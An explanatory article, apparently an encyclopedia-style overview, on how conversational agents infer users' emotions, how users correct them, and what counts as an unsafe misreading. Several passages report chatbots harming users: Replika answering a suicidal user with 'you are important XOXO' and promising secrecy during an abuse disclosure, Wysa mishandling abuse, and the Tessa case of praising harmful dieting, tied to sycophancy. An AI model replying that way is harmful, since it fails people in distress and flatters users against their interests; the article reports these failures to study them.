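# User correction of inferred emotions in conversational agents, and whether it prevents unsafe misreadings

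## How conversational agents infer emotions, and what counts as an unsafe misreading

Conversational agents are programs that talk with people in text or speech, from customer-service bots to companion apps and general assistants such as ChatGPT. Many of them estimate what the user is feeling and adapt their replies accordingly. Researchers call this estimation emotion recognition in conversation. It is a branch of affective computing, the field concerned with machines that detect or simulate emotion. The estimates are often wrong, so some agents ask the user to confirm or correct them. The user's answer can be used to repair the conversation, to retrain the part of the system that made the estimate, or to train the part that writes the replies.

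People increasingly bring personal problems to conversational agents. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 13% of US adolescents and young adults had used language models for mental-health advice, rising to 22% among those aged 18 to 21. Whether letting users correct an agent makes it safer depends on what caused the misreading and whether the correction reaches the part of the system at fault.

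### From words, voice and face to a probability

An emotion classifier is a model, sometimes a language model, that assigns probabilities to a user's possible emotional states. The simplest classifiers use only the text of the latest message. Others also use the sound of the voice, images of the face, and earlier turns of the conversation. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that uses all four inputs. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) takes in the dialogue history, frames of the speaker's face, and a description of the voice. Two smaller encoders process the words and sound of the latest utterance, and a final layer converts the combined outputs into one score per emotion.

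How much each input helps depends heavily on the type of conversation. The two dominant research datasets are MELD, which consists of lines from the sitcom *Friends*, and IEMOCAP, which consists of long two-person dialogues between actors. *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) reports that earlier turns kept improving recognition on IEMOCAP until the system had 10 to 30 of them, while on MELD, where dialogues are much shorter, the benefit levelled off at once. The value of voice varies too. In *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026), a language model given only the transcript beat every speech baseline on MELD but lost to every speech encoder on IEMOCAP. Most of the emotion in a sitcom script is in the words, which may not be true when a tired person is talking on the phone.

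An emotion classifier's output is either categorical or dimensional. Categorical classifiers choose from a fixed list, such as MELD's anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral, sadness and surprise. Dimensional classifiers place the user on continuous scales, usually valence (negative to positive) and activation or arousal (calm to excited). Rage and exhaustion, for example, both have negative valence but differ widely in activation.

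A categorical classifier first computes a raw score $z_c$ for each category $c$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

In an invented exchange that will serve as the running example, a user writes "I'm fine, it's just been a long week." The classifier has three categories and gives raw scores of 1.70 for sadness, 1.25 for neutral and 0 for anger. The exponentials of these scores are about 5.47, 3.49 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.55 for sadness, 0.35 for neutral and 0.10 for anger.

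The 0.55 is a share among only three options. If the user is tired, the classifier can't assign any probability to tiredness, because the list doesn't contain it. The probabilities also depend on the training labels. The usual training penalty for each example is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled emotion. If this message were labelled sadness, the penalty would be −ln 0.55, about 0.60; if it were labelled neutral, the penalty would be −ln 0.35, about 1.05. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty, so whoever supplies the label determines the direction of the adjustment.

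A large language model can infer emotions without a separate classifier. A developer can give it the dialogue and a list of emotions and ask for one label, or just have it write a reply. Even without a label, the model holds some internal representation of the user's state. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that six basic emotions and neutral text occupy clearly separate regions in the final layer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models arrange emotions in a tree, with specific feelings under general ones, and that the shape of the tree predicts how well a model recognises emotion. A model's output can still differ from its internal representation. *CLEAR* compared the labels that one trained model generated with those that a classifier derived from the model's internal state, and the two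 sets did not match. Correction is harder when an agent produces no explicit label, because there is no score to inspect and the inference a user would want to correct may show only in the tone of the reply.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

"The user's emotion" can mean at least three things. Felt emotion is what the user reports experiencing. Expressed emotion is what the user's words, voice and face show. Perceived emotion is what an outside observer or annotator judges the user to be feeling. The user in the invented message might feel frightened, express mild weariness, and seem neutral to an annotator.

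Training labels usually record perceived emotion. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, note that large speech datasets typically contain only observers' labels, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, make the same point about text. A classifier that scores perfectly on such data has learned to predict what observers would say, and observers often disagree with the person they are labelling about what that person feels.

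Some emotion labels record imitated emotion. In *An Empathetic AI Coach for Self-Attachment Therapy*, Alazraki, Ghachem and colleagues (2021) built a therapy chatbot that asks how the user feels and uses a classifier to sort the answer into one of four categories. The training sentences came partly from crowd workers who answered "How are you feeling?" as if they were sad, angry, anxious or happy. The classifier reached about 95% accuracy on held-out sentences of the same kind. In a trial with 16 people, 63% agreed that the chatbot had guessed their emotions well. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of people, but Alazraki and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on imitated emotion may perform poorly on real emotion.

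Deliberate concealment widens the gap further. People commonly say "I'm fine" both when they are fine and when they are hiding something. *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* (2026) proposes a dataset and model to distinguish people who conceal an emotion from people whose face and words merely happen to conflict, but it is a research plan with no results yet.

### The correction loop

If the classifier cannot detect what the user feels, the obvious remedy is for the agent to ask. The full cycle has five steps, illustrated here with the invented exchange.

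1. Infer. The classifier gives sadness 0.55, neutral 0.35, anger 0.10.
2. Ask. The agent puts a confirmation question, one that states the inference and asks whether it is right: "It sounds as if this week has left you feeling down. Is that so?"
3. Answer. The user replies "No, just tired." This is a correction, a statement or action indicating that the inferred emotion is wrong. It happens to include a replacement; a bare "no" would count too.
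4. Update. Some part of the system changes in response.
5. Reply. The agent answers in the light of the change, perhaps by dropping the consolation and asking about the week.

Most of the complexity is in step 4, because the update can be made in three places. The easiest to update is the current conversation. The correction stays in the dialogue history, the agent uses it in the next reply, and no model parameters change.

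The second place a correction can take effect is the classifier. The message and the user's own label become a new training example, either for that user alone (personalisation) or for everybody. A better classifier helps only if a later part of the system uses its output. For example, if an agent writes the same reply for sadness and for neutral, telling them apart does not improve the reply.

The third is the reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score replies. Developers then use those scores to train the agent. Here the user's reaction counts as evidence about the reply, and the effect reaches people who took no part in the exchange. This update acts most directly on what the agent writes, but it also risks teaching the agent to write whatever users reward.

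### How accurate recognition is now

The usual measure is F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of detections that were right with the share of real cases the system caught. Macro F1 averages the scores for each emotion equally, while weighted F1 gives more weight to common emotions.

On MELD, *CLEAR* matches the official label for 70% of lines, compared with 72% for the best competing system in its comparison. On IEMOCAP, it reaches 77%. These totals overstate how well the systems recognize emotions, because neutral lines make up 48% of MELD's test set and are the easiest to get right. The results are much weaker when broken down by emotion. This is true both of systems trained on the task, such as *CLEAR* and the one in *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), and of the general language models that Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues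 (2026) prompted without task-specific training in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*.

| F1 on MELD | Neutral | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLEAR*, trained on the task | 82 | 61 | 50 | 40 |
| *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, trained on the task | 81 | 63 | 50 | 31 |
| LLaMA-70B, prompted (Ben Khalifa and colleagues) | 72 | 56 | 47 | 33 |
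| Mistral-7B, prompted (Ben Khalifa and colleagues) | 71 | 43 | 40 | 25 |

Sadness and fear, the two emotions that matter most for someone in trouble, have the lowest scores. The fear scores come from only 50 test lines, so differences of a few points mean little. *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that prompted models also often assigned an emotion to neutral lines. The best macro F1 for these models on MELD was about 45, well below that of trained systems.

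Part of the problem is the labels used to score the models, because people often disagree about which emotion an utterance expresses. Ben Khalifa and colleagues had four people relabel 200 utterances from each of four collections and counted the original label as a fifth vote. At least four of the five votes agreed in only 35% of cases, and most of those cases were neutral. When the researchers accepted any label that at least one human had chosen, the accuracy of eight language models rose to between 70% and 97%. This test is lenient because five people who disagree can supply three or four acceptable answers, yet the models still mostly missed fear and disgust.

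In the same study, the error rate on everyday dialogues was about 45 to 50% for utterances containing a negation or an exclamation mark. Users tend to phrase corrections as negations ("I'm not sad, just tired"), so an agent that reruns its classifier on the user's answer is applying it to one of the sentence types on which it is least accurate.

All of these scores concern perceived emotion. Scores for felt emotion are much lower. Lubrano and colleagues built a benchmark from 200 real conversations in which 11 participants talked with language models and tagged their own mood shifts turn by turn, using a list of 20 mood words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to predict the tags. Exact-match F1 was between 11 and 14. Exact matching is a harsh test because the list contains near-synonyms such as "jittery" and "nervous", but partial credit for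 close guesses raised the scores only to between 23 and 28. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared models' guesses with emotions that Reddit users had named in their own posts. It also found poor alignment, and the models tended to fall back on common words like "anxious" and "frustrated".

Models do no better on the dimensional scales. El-Tawil and colleagues tested models on unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own state, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Models trained on observers' labels scored about 0 for activation and 0.3 for valence. Agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 where the content mattered a great deal to the speaker, but a language model judged how much it mattered, so human raters need to check that result.

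### Misreadings by consequence

At these error rates, it matters which errors cause harm. An unsafe misreading is a wrong reading of a user's emotional state that leads to a reply likely to harm the user. Accuracy tables count every error equally, so they do not show which misreadings are unsafe. It makes more sense to classify misreadings by their consequences.

Most end in an irrelevant reply. The user was tired, the agent offers sympathy for sadness, and the user is mildly annoyed.

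A missed signal is distress or danger that the system fails to detect. Suppose a user who writes "I'm fine" has spent the week thinking about suicide. An agent that wishes them a restful weekend has missed the signal. An agent that infers sadness, the classifier's top category, and suggests a warm bath has also missed it, even though an annotator might mark "sadness" as correct. Current models often miss hidden emotions. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, gave nine models expert-written test items on apparent and hidden emotions. In English, the best score was 60% on apparent emotions and 38% on hidden ones.

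False alarms are the reverse error, in which an agent infers distress or danger where there is none. In the same tests, most models overestimated the severity of a crisis when the signals conflicted. One item described a user who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday, and several models still rated the risk as elevated. The invented message closely resembles that item. A false alarm does less harm than a missed signal, but a person who gets a scripted crisis response after mentioning a long week may be less candid next time.

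The last consequence is that the agent praises or agrees with something harmful. If the user adds, cheerfully, that skipping dinner all week has at least helped them lose weight, an agent that detects joy and congratulates them does harm, even though "joy" may be the correct label. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa is a known case of this kind of harm. The problem overlaps with sycophancy, an agent's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

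Mental-health workers who tried two popular apps encountered several of these failures. For *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) recruited two trainee psychotherapists, two assistant psychologists, two crisis-line volunteers, a social worker and a social care worker. In June and July 2023, each of the eight talked to Wysa, an app presented as a mental-health tool, and Replika, a companion app with mental-health features. They played clients like those they met at work, for about 10 to 15 minutes per app, though some went on for more than 30. They then filled in a questionnaire on trust in automated systems and were interviewed for 60 to 90 minutes.

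The participants objected to several of the apps' responses. When the social worker told Wysa that she was being abused, it proposed a grounding exercise. It could not understand a user who was homeless, and when a volunteer played someone raped as a minor, it blurred out the age. Replika suggested exchanging selfies during a disclosure of abuse and assured the user that nobody would find out about the messages, although abusers often search their victims' phones. When a volunteer said he felt suicidal, it replied "you are important XOXO". Both apps eventually recognised a crisis, but only after quite direct language; "I don't want to go on any longer" was not enough. The participants did approve of Wysa declining to diagnose. Trust scores were middling to low for both apps and did not differ significantly between them.

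This is good evidence that such failures occur, but it doesn't show how often. The sample was very small and fairly junior (1.9 years of experience on average), and some participants were contacts of the first author. The distress was role-played, and the apps were mid-2023 versions, well behind current language models.

### Reading correctly and replying badly

Some of the worst responses in that study may not have come from misreading emotion. Replika was unlikely to have sent "You are important XOXO" to a user it had classified as cheerful, so it had probably detected distress, but the reply was still dreadful. Wysa offered a grounding exercise, a standard technique for acute distress, which suggests that the app identified the feeling roughly correctly but missed the situation that caused it.

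Tests of language models show the same gap between recognizing emotions and conversing well about them. Lv and colleagues also had the nine models hold emotional conversations and ranked them through pairwise comparisons. In English, GPT-5 came second on recognition but eighth on conversation, and in Chinese it came last on conversation. Kimi K2 came first on English conversation despite much weaker recognition. Responding to a woman whose husband had come home late, without a gift, to an anniversary dinner she had cooked, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options. Preferred replies are not necessarily safe, however. GPT-5 also ranked second in English on helping users regulate their emotions, so its low overall rank is probably largely due to style.

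Lubrano and colleagues found a similar result using a different method. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest partial-credit score for guessing participants' moods, but its ranking of candidate replies had almost no relation to the participants' own. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which replies people preferred.

A confirmation question checks only whether the agent has inferred the user's emotion correctly. If Wysa had asked the social worker's character whether she was distressed, she would have said yes, and Wysa would still have offered the grounding exercise.

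## How an agent asks about an emotion and how users correct it

The most direct way for an agent to find out that it has misread someone is to ask a confirmation question. It can also ask an open question, offer a list of emotions, show its inference as a label that the user can edit, or let the user set how readily it reacts to signs of emotion. Or it can ask nothing and watch for unprompted corrections. The table applies each form to the invented user who wrote "I'm fine, it's just been a long week" and was only tired.

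| Form | What the user sees | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation question | "It sounds as if this week has left you feeling down. Is that so?" | Yes or no, sometimes with a replacement |
| Open question | "What made it so long?" | Free text that the agent has to interpret |
| List of emotions | Sad, calm, angry, tired, none of these | One chosen category |
| Editable label | A "sad" tag beside the message, with a menu | The message, the old label and the new one |
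| Sensitivity setting | A slider from "rarely react to my mood" to "often" | One number that governs all later messages |
| Unprompted correction | No question; the user writes "I said I was fine" | A guess that the last reply was wrong |

### Naming an emotion and asking whether it fits

*CuentosIE* (Ferrández, Lavigne-Cerván and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that relies on confirmation questions. It teaches Spanish speakers about emotions through short tales with a moral. It invites the user to talk about how they are, assigns each message to one of 30 emotions, and asks whether the user agrees. When one user mentioned a night of insomnia, the classifier chose "tension". The chatbot defined tension as restlessness and discomfort, asked "Do you think that your current emotional state is identified with this emotion?" and added a quotation about insomnia. At the end of the chat, it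 recommends tales about the emotions it has detected.

The definition is useful because, with 30 categories, the user and the designers may mean different things by "tension". Without a definition, a user who answers "no" might be rejecting the word rather than the feeling.

Even a clear "no" carries little information. With 30 categories, it leaves 29 candidates. In the invented exchange, the classifier gave sadness 0.55, neutral 0.35 and anger 0.10. If the user says only that they aren't sad, the agent can set sadness to zero and rescale neutral and anger to 0.78 and 0.22. It then gives neutral a higher probability than it first gave sadness, and tiredness is still not on the list.

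A follow-up question can fix this, and CuentosIE already uses one elsewhere in the program. After a tale, the chatbot may ask whether the tale deals with certain emotions. If the user disagrees, it asks which emotions they would name instead. Ferrández and colleagues describe no equivalent step for the user's own feelings. They also describe no way for a user's denial to retrain the classifier or remove an emotion from the list used for recommendations. The program stores every exchange with its time so that a teacher or psychologist can follow a user who has agreed to share their identity.

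The sample replies show how people correct a chatbot. One user wrote that they weren't feeling very sad but had been low on energy. Another denied feeling humiliated and explained that nobody seemed to be judging them. Five of the eight printed replies contain a negation, and emotion classifiers do badly on negated sentences. CuentosIE classifies every message, including denials, so a user who writes "I do not have emotions of humiliation" could well be asked about humiliation again.

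Users gave the program an average score of 7.8 out of 10 in 727 survey forms, 605 of them from under-18s. The chat about emotions scored slightly lower than the search for tales (7.5 against 7.9), and one user complained that the chatbot sometimes "gives incoherent emotions". The classifier was about 85% accurate, but Ferrández and colleagues measured this on definitions, encyclopedia pages and synonyms of emotions, not on anything users wrote, so it doesn't contradict the complaint. They do not report how often users answered "no", which would be more informative.

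### Open questions and lists

People usually find out how a friend feels without naming an emotion. They ask how the day is going, or clown around a little to see whether the friend smiles. *Intentional Inference of Emotions*, a project by Jin Joo Lee at the MIT Media Lab, gives a social agent this approach. The agent aims to infer its partner's emotions correctly, and tries different behaviours to reduce its uncertainty.

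The project's worked case is a storyteller who needs to know whether a listener is paying attention. Lee modelled it as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard framework for choosing actions when the state that matters is hidden. The agent keeps a probability $b(s)$ for each possible state $s$. After it takes an action $a$ and makes an observation $o$, it revises those probabilities:

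$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum accounts for the possibility that the state has changed. The factor in front of it is the probability of that observation if the new state is $s'$. A POMDP also assigns a reward to each combination of action and state, so the agent can compare the benefit of better information with the penalty for getting it.

Suppose the agent in the invented exchange asks "What made it so long?" and the user, whose mood hasn't changed, describes late nights finishing a report. Suppose also that a sad person would answer this way with probability 0.2, a neutral person with 0.6 and an angry person with 0.3. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities gives 0.11, 0.21 and 0.03. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.31 for sadness, 0.60 for neutral and 0.09 for anger. The most likely category is now neutral instead of sadness, although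 nobody has mentioned an emotion.

The agent still has to interpret the user's answer, and it may do so with the same classifier that made the original mistake. The user also never learns that the agent made an inference they could correct. MIT Media Lab states that the POMDP model judges a listener's attention more accurately, but gives no figures. A support chatbot also needs much finer distinctions than attentive or inattentive.

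When users pick an emotion from a list, the agent doesn't have to interpret their answer. A list fails when the right word is missing, or when it has so many near-synonyms that the choice is arbitrary, as with the 20-word mood list that Lubrano and colleagues used. A grid of valence and activation avoids both problems, but it can't distinguish emotions that share a position, such as fear and anger.

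*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of this kind to check an agent's inferences. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a small humanoid robot whose dialogue came from GPT-4. The robot was proactive, meaning that it opened the conversation and steered it towards a target emotion it was instructed not to name. One module inferred emotions from the user's face, and GPT-4 inferred them from the user's words. The researchers compared both sets of inferences with what users reported feeling.

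Even when Dragut and colleagues counted only the emotions the face module could output, it was right just 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random choice. People concentrating on a robot tend to look stern, and of the eight users who reported feeling attentive, the module labelled five as disgusted. The language module did better, at 45%. It recognised happiness in 12 of 14 cases but missed calm in seven of nine and attention in seven of eight. It also confused the emotion in a story with the emotion of the person telling it. For example, it could label a user as frightened if they recalled being scared and then finding the incident funny.

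Users gave their self-reports to the researchers and not to the robot, so they could not correct these errors during the conversation. Yet they rated the robot's understanding of their emotions at an average of 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second. The second conversation always aimed at happiness, which may explain part of the rise. Even so, users can apparently be fairly content with an agent that misreads them about half the time, provided it never tells them what it has inferred, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent reads people correctly.

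### Labels and settings that users control

An editable label makes the inference visible without interrupting the conversation. When a user changes "sad" to "tired", the system gets a complete training example. An unchanged label is much harder to interpret, because it may be right, or the user may not have noticed it or thought it worth fixing. If the developer counts unchanged labels as confirmed, the classifier will train largely on its own guesses.

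Users who can edit an agent's instructions can also correct it in advance. In *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 22 people with moderate to high social loneliness build their own support chatbots over seven to ten days, using a tool called ChatLab. Participants filled in text boxes about themselves and the persona they wanted, and the tool combined these into a prompt that they could edit. They could also choose the chatbot's voice, avatar and underlying language model. A user of such a tool could write "when I say I'm tired, don't assume I'm sad". The instruction would apply to every later conversation, which is a drawback when "tired" does mean sad.

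Zheng and colleagues then asked participants to design the features they had missed. Participants wanted more control over what the chatbot kept, through adjustable memory and the ability to manage past conversations. They also wanted it to infer more about them by tracking their online activity, surroundings and emotional states. They hoped an AI assistant and a user community would reduce the work of customisation, which suggests that many people would not use an elaborate control panel. Participants only proposed these features in design exercises, and nobody tested whether they would improve the chatbots' replies.

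A sensitivity setting takes less work for the user. It changes how probable an emotion must be before the agent reacts to it. In the invented exchange, sadness has a probability of 0.55, so the agent offers sympathy with the threshold at 0.5 but doesn't comment on the user's mood at 0.6. Since the setting isn't tied to any particular message, it can't be used to teach the classifier what it got wrong. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms but increases missed signals. Someone who finds the sympathy irritating may turn the sensitivity down in a good month and have forgotten about it when a bad one comes.

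In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 106 studies of how people deal with software agents and robots. In one of these studies, Newman and colleagues found that the preferences people state at the start of a session often diverge from their behaviour and drift over time. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that agents adapt to what users do during the interaction rather than rely on what they said at the start.

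### Corrections nobody asked for

Users often correct an agent without any invitation. Azaria and Nivasch worked on detecting this in voice assistants, where a user whose command fails will usually try again in slightly different words. For *The Multimodal Correction Detection Problem* (2019), they collected spoken commands that people had given to LIA, an experimental assistant that could send emails and learn new commands. They labelled each pair of consecutive commands by hand, using three labels:

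- New command: the first command worked and the user moved on.
- Command correction: the assistant misunderstood or couldn't carry out the request, so the user rephrased it. One user said "I'm running late", got an apology, and then said "tell Tom I'm running late".
- Transcription correction: the speech recogniser misheard. After the assistant had looked up "the present of the United States", the user asked again about the president.

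The last two labels call for different repairs. After a transcription error, the developer should improve the speech recogniser. After a command correction, the assistant should undo what it did and learn that the first phrasing meant the same as the second.

A correction may change a name or a number, so checking whether two commands mean the same thing isn't enough. The order can matter too: a user who switches from "compose an email" to "create an email" may have found out that the assistant doesn't know the word "compose". Azaria and Nivasch used the sound of the voice as well as the transcript, because people tend to slow down or stress a word when they repeat themselves. *SAIF* (Azaria and Nivasch, 2020) describes a later system that also uses the assistant's record of whether the previous command succeeded. Their 2019 paper sets out the problem and the data but reports no accuracy.

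Detecting corrections of an inferred emotion is harder. An assistant can check whether it created an email, but delivering a consoling reply doesn't show whether the agent inferred the right emotion. Feelings also change during a conversation, so "I'm all right now" may mean that the agent was wrong, or that it was right and has helped. A developer who treats every such message as a correction would train the classifier to count some correct detections as mistakes.

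Many unprompted signals are even vaguer. Dragut and colleagues observed users losing interest when the robot's jokes felt forced or when it failed to adapt to their frustration. These users gave one-word answers, said they didn't know what to say, or abruptly changed the subject. This is implicit feedback, evidence of error that comes from behaviour rather than from an answer to a question. The agent can tell from it that something has gone wrong, but not whether it misread the emotion, chose a dull topic, or talked too much. Withdrawn and distressed people also give short answers, so an agent that always backs off in response may do so when somebody needs help.

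### When to ask

Asking is worthwhile when a question costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose that the agent can either reply on the basis of its top category or ask first, and that the user's answer is always right. Let $p$ be the highest probability, $W$ the cost of a reply based on a wrong reading, and $A$ the cost of asking. If the agent replies at once, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)W$. If it asks, it pays $A$ every time, but the reply that follows rests on the right emotion. The agent should therefore ask when

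$$(1-p) \times W > A$$

In the invented exchange, $p$ is 0.55, so the first factor is 0.45. The agent should ask its question if a wrong reply would be more than about 2.2 times as bad as asking.

Dividing both sides by $W$ shows that a question is justified when the agent's doubt, $1-p$, exceeds $A/W$. The worse a mistake would be, the less doubt the agent needs. In the table below, the burden of asking, $A$, is 1 unit.

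| Cost of a wrong reply | Doubt needed to justify a question | Expected cost of replying at once to the invented message | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 0.50 | 0.90 | Reply |
| 5 | Above 0.20 | 2.25 | Ask |
| 50 | Above 0.02 | 22.50 | Ask |

At a cost of 50, an agent that is 97% sure should still ask, because 0.03 × 50 is 1.5.

A single figure for the cost of a wrong reply is too crude, however. Sympathy offered to a tired person does much less harm than good cheer offered to a grieving one. If $L(r,c)$ is the cost of giving reply $r$ to a user whose true state is $c$, the agent should find the reply with the lowest expected cost and ask only if even that reply is more expensive than a question:

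$$\min_r \sum_c p_c \, L(r,c) > A$$

If a sympathetic reply carries a penalty of 0 when the user is sad, 1.5 when they are neutral and 4 when they are angry, its expected penalty is 0.35 × 1.5 + 0.10 × 4 = 0.925. This is less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so the agent should offer sympathy without asking. Under the simpler rule, with a flat penalty of 5, the agent would have asked. A reply that suited both a sad person and a tired one would have an even lower expected penalty, and in ordinary conversation that is often the best solution.

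Both rules depend on the classifier's probabilities, which can be wrong in two ways. First, the classifier may be overconfident. If it reports 97% confidence but is right only 70% of the time at that level, the real doubt is 0.30, and the agent will ask far too rarely. Second, an emotion missing from the classifier's list has a probability of zero. If the list contains only sadness, neutral and anger, the possibility that the user is in danger adds nothing to the sum, however harmful a mistake would be. A developer has to add danger to the list, or detect it separately, before that harm can affect the decision.

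A second question in the same conversation probably annoys people more than the first, and a tenth would drive most of them away. CuentosIE asks for confirmation after every message, regardless of the classifier's confidence. That may be reasonable in a lesson about emotions, but it would be exhausting in an app that somebody opened for company.

### What being asked or read does to users

Studies of agents in general suggest that asking questions has drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues cite Aneja and colleagues, who found that an agent seemed less intelligent when it repeated itself or asked for clarification, and Edwards and colleagues, who found that people had little patience for interruptions that weren't urgent. They also cite Cai and colleagues, who found that a music chatbot that offered a lot of guidance could make users more self-aware but also seemed less useful. None of these studies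 measured the drawbacks of asking users to confirm an emotion, so the value of $A$ remains a guess.

Some people dislike having a machine read their emotions at all. "Bots with Empathy" (Han, Yin and Zhang, *MIS Quarterly*) reports three experiments on customer-service chatbots, one of which used a live language model. The chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions, much as a human employee might say "I share your frustration". According to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026), these messages often triggered reactance, the negative response people have when they feel that something threatens their control or crosses their boundaries. Customers' discomfort with a nonhuman system recognising their emotions made the chatbot seem less competent and lowered ratings of service quality and satisfaction.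 The university's summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes.

The same researchers had earlier proposed more mixed effects. In *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) argued that empathy about a customer's bad experience with a product improves ratings by making the chatbot seem warmer, but empathy about the chatbot's own failure lowers them by making it seem less competent. They described their laboratory evidence as suggestive. If empathy about its own failure also lowers ratings when an agent has misread an emotion, the agent would do better to change its reply after a correction than to dwell on how frustrating the mistake must have been.

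These results may not apply to agents that ask users to confirm an inferred emotion. The question could cause the same discomfort, because it reveals that a machine has been reading the user's feelings. But it also lets the user reject the reading, which might restore the sense of control whose loss causes reactance. Settling this would require an experiment that compares stating the emotion with asking about it. The setting also matters, since a customer seeking a refund has different expectations from someone who has opened an app to talk about their week.

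An older study found that people hardly minded wrong readings, though the emotions were other people's rather than their own. *Challenges in Providing Automatic Affective Feedback in Instant Messaging Applications* (Huang, Huang and Ku, 2017) tested EmotionPush, an app that marked incoming Facebook messages with one of seven colours to show the sender's emotion. Twenty people used it for two weeks, and the app recorded more than 62,000 messages. The classifier was crude by today's standards and made obvious errors, such as marking an offer to reset a computer as fear. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated the harm from wrong colours at 0.85 and the help from right ones at 2.5.

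The participants were the recipients of the messages, but a wrong colour may do more harm to the sender. One participant said that they wouldn't open a chat marked in red because it might spoil their mood. If the app marked a frightened sender's message as angry, the sender would get no answer, and the recipient would have no reason to report any harm. Wrong colours sometimes led to a kind of correction, because participants found them funny and asked their friends what they had really felt. The app had no way to record the answers, although Huang and colleagues planned to let users report emotions in a later version.

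### Who repairs the mistake

After an agent misreads someone, either the agent or the user can work to correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues base their advice mainly on a 2022 study by Foosherian and colleagues, which compared three ways of handling phrasing that an agent didn't understand: the agent learned the user's wording, the user learned the agent's, or they shared the effort. People liked sharing the effort best and having to adapt themselves least. For emotions, sharing might mean that the agent offers two or three likely readings and the user picks one or supplies another. A user in distress may have little energy even for choosing, and the preference for sharing may not carry over to emotions because the study tested misunderstood wording.

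An agent can also notice and correct its own mistake, which seems to help it keep the user's trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), Sen and Lee had 120 people chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly social chatbot. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, one group read a correction on a webpage, another got it from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the third got it from Drew. The three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs, but they affected Drew's reputation differently.

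| Average rating of Drew, out of 7 | Drew corrected itself | Dr. Kerry corrected it | A webpage corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.59 | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Expertise | 5.52 | 4.72 | 4.78 |

These differences are medium-sized and held up under several statistical tests. Participants said that a chatbot willing to check its own claims seemed honest, and some said they had lost no trust in it. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repairs an error without damaging credibility. But no group talked to a Drew that had made no mistake, so their design supports only the claim that self-correction does less damage than correction by somebody else.

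An agent can check a false claim about the iron content of spinach by looking it up, but its evidence about a feeling usually comes from the user. When the user writes "No, just tired", the user has made the correction and the agent can only accept it gracefully. To correct itself in the experiment's sense, the agent would have to notice from later messages that its reading no longer fits and say so before the user does, with a message such as "I took you to be sad, but it sounds more like exhaustion." This new inference may also be wrong.

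Trust is not a good measure of safety either. Zhu and colleagues cite Daronnat's finding, from research on a collaborative game, that people lose more trust in an agent that acts wrongly than in one that fails to act. Applied to emotions, this would mean that users lose more trust over a false alarm than over a missed signal, which they often don't notice. A developer who adjusts an agent to maximise trust would then make it speak up less often, and it would miss more of the people who write "I'm fine" when they aren't.

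## How reliable a user's correction is

Someone who writes "I'm fine" when they aren't can just as easily reject a correct inference by answering "No, just tired." Yet researchers tend to treat users' own reports as the truth. Dragut and colleagues, for example, describe the emotions their 20 participants reported as the objective "ground truth" of what those people felt. That is reasonable for scoring a classifier, since there is no better standard, but treating any single answer as the truth is a much stronger claim, especially when a machine has just prompted the answer by naming an emotion.

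### Why the user comes first

The user knows how they feel, what happened during the week and what the message left out, while the classifier has only the signals it receives. *Speejis* (2025) describes a tool that adds emojis to voice messages to show the speaker's emotion. While talking to the interviewer, one participant realised that their voice dropped at the end of sentences. They understood why the tool read them as sad, but said "that is not my feeling". It was just how they spoke, which nobody could have learned from the recording alone.

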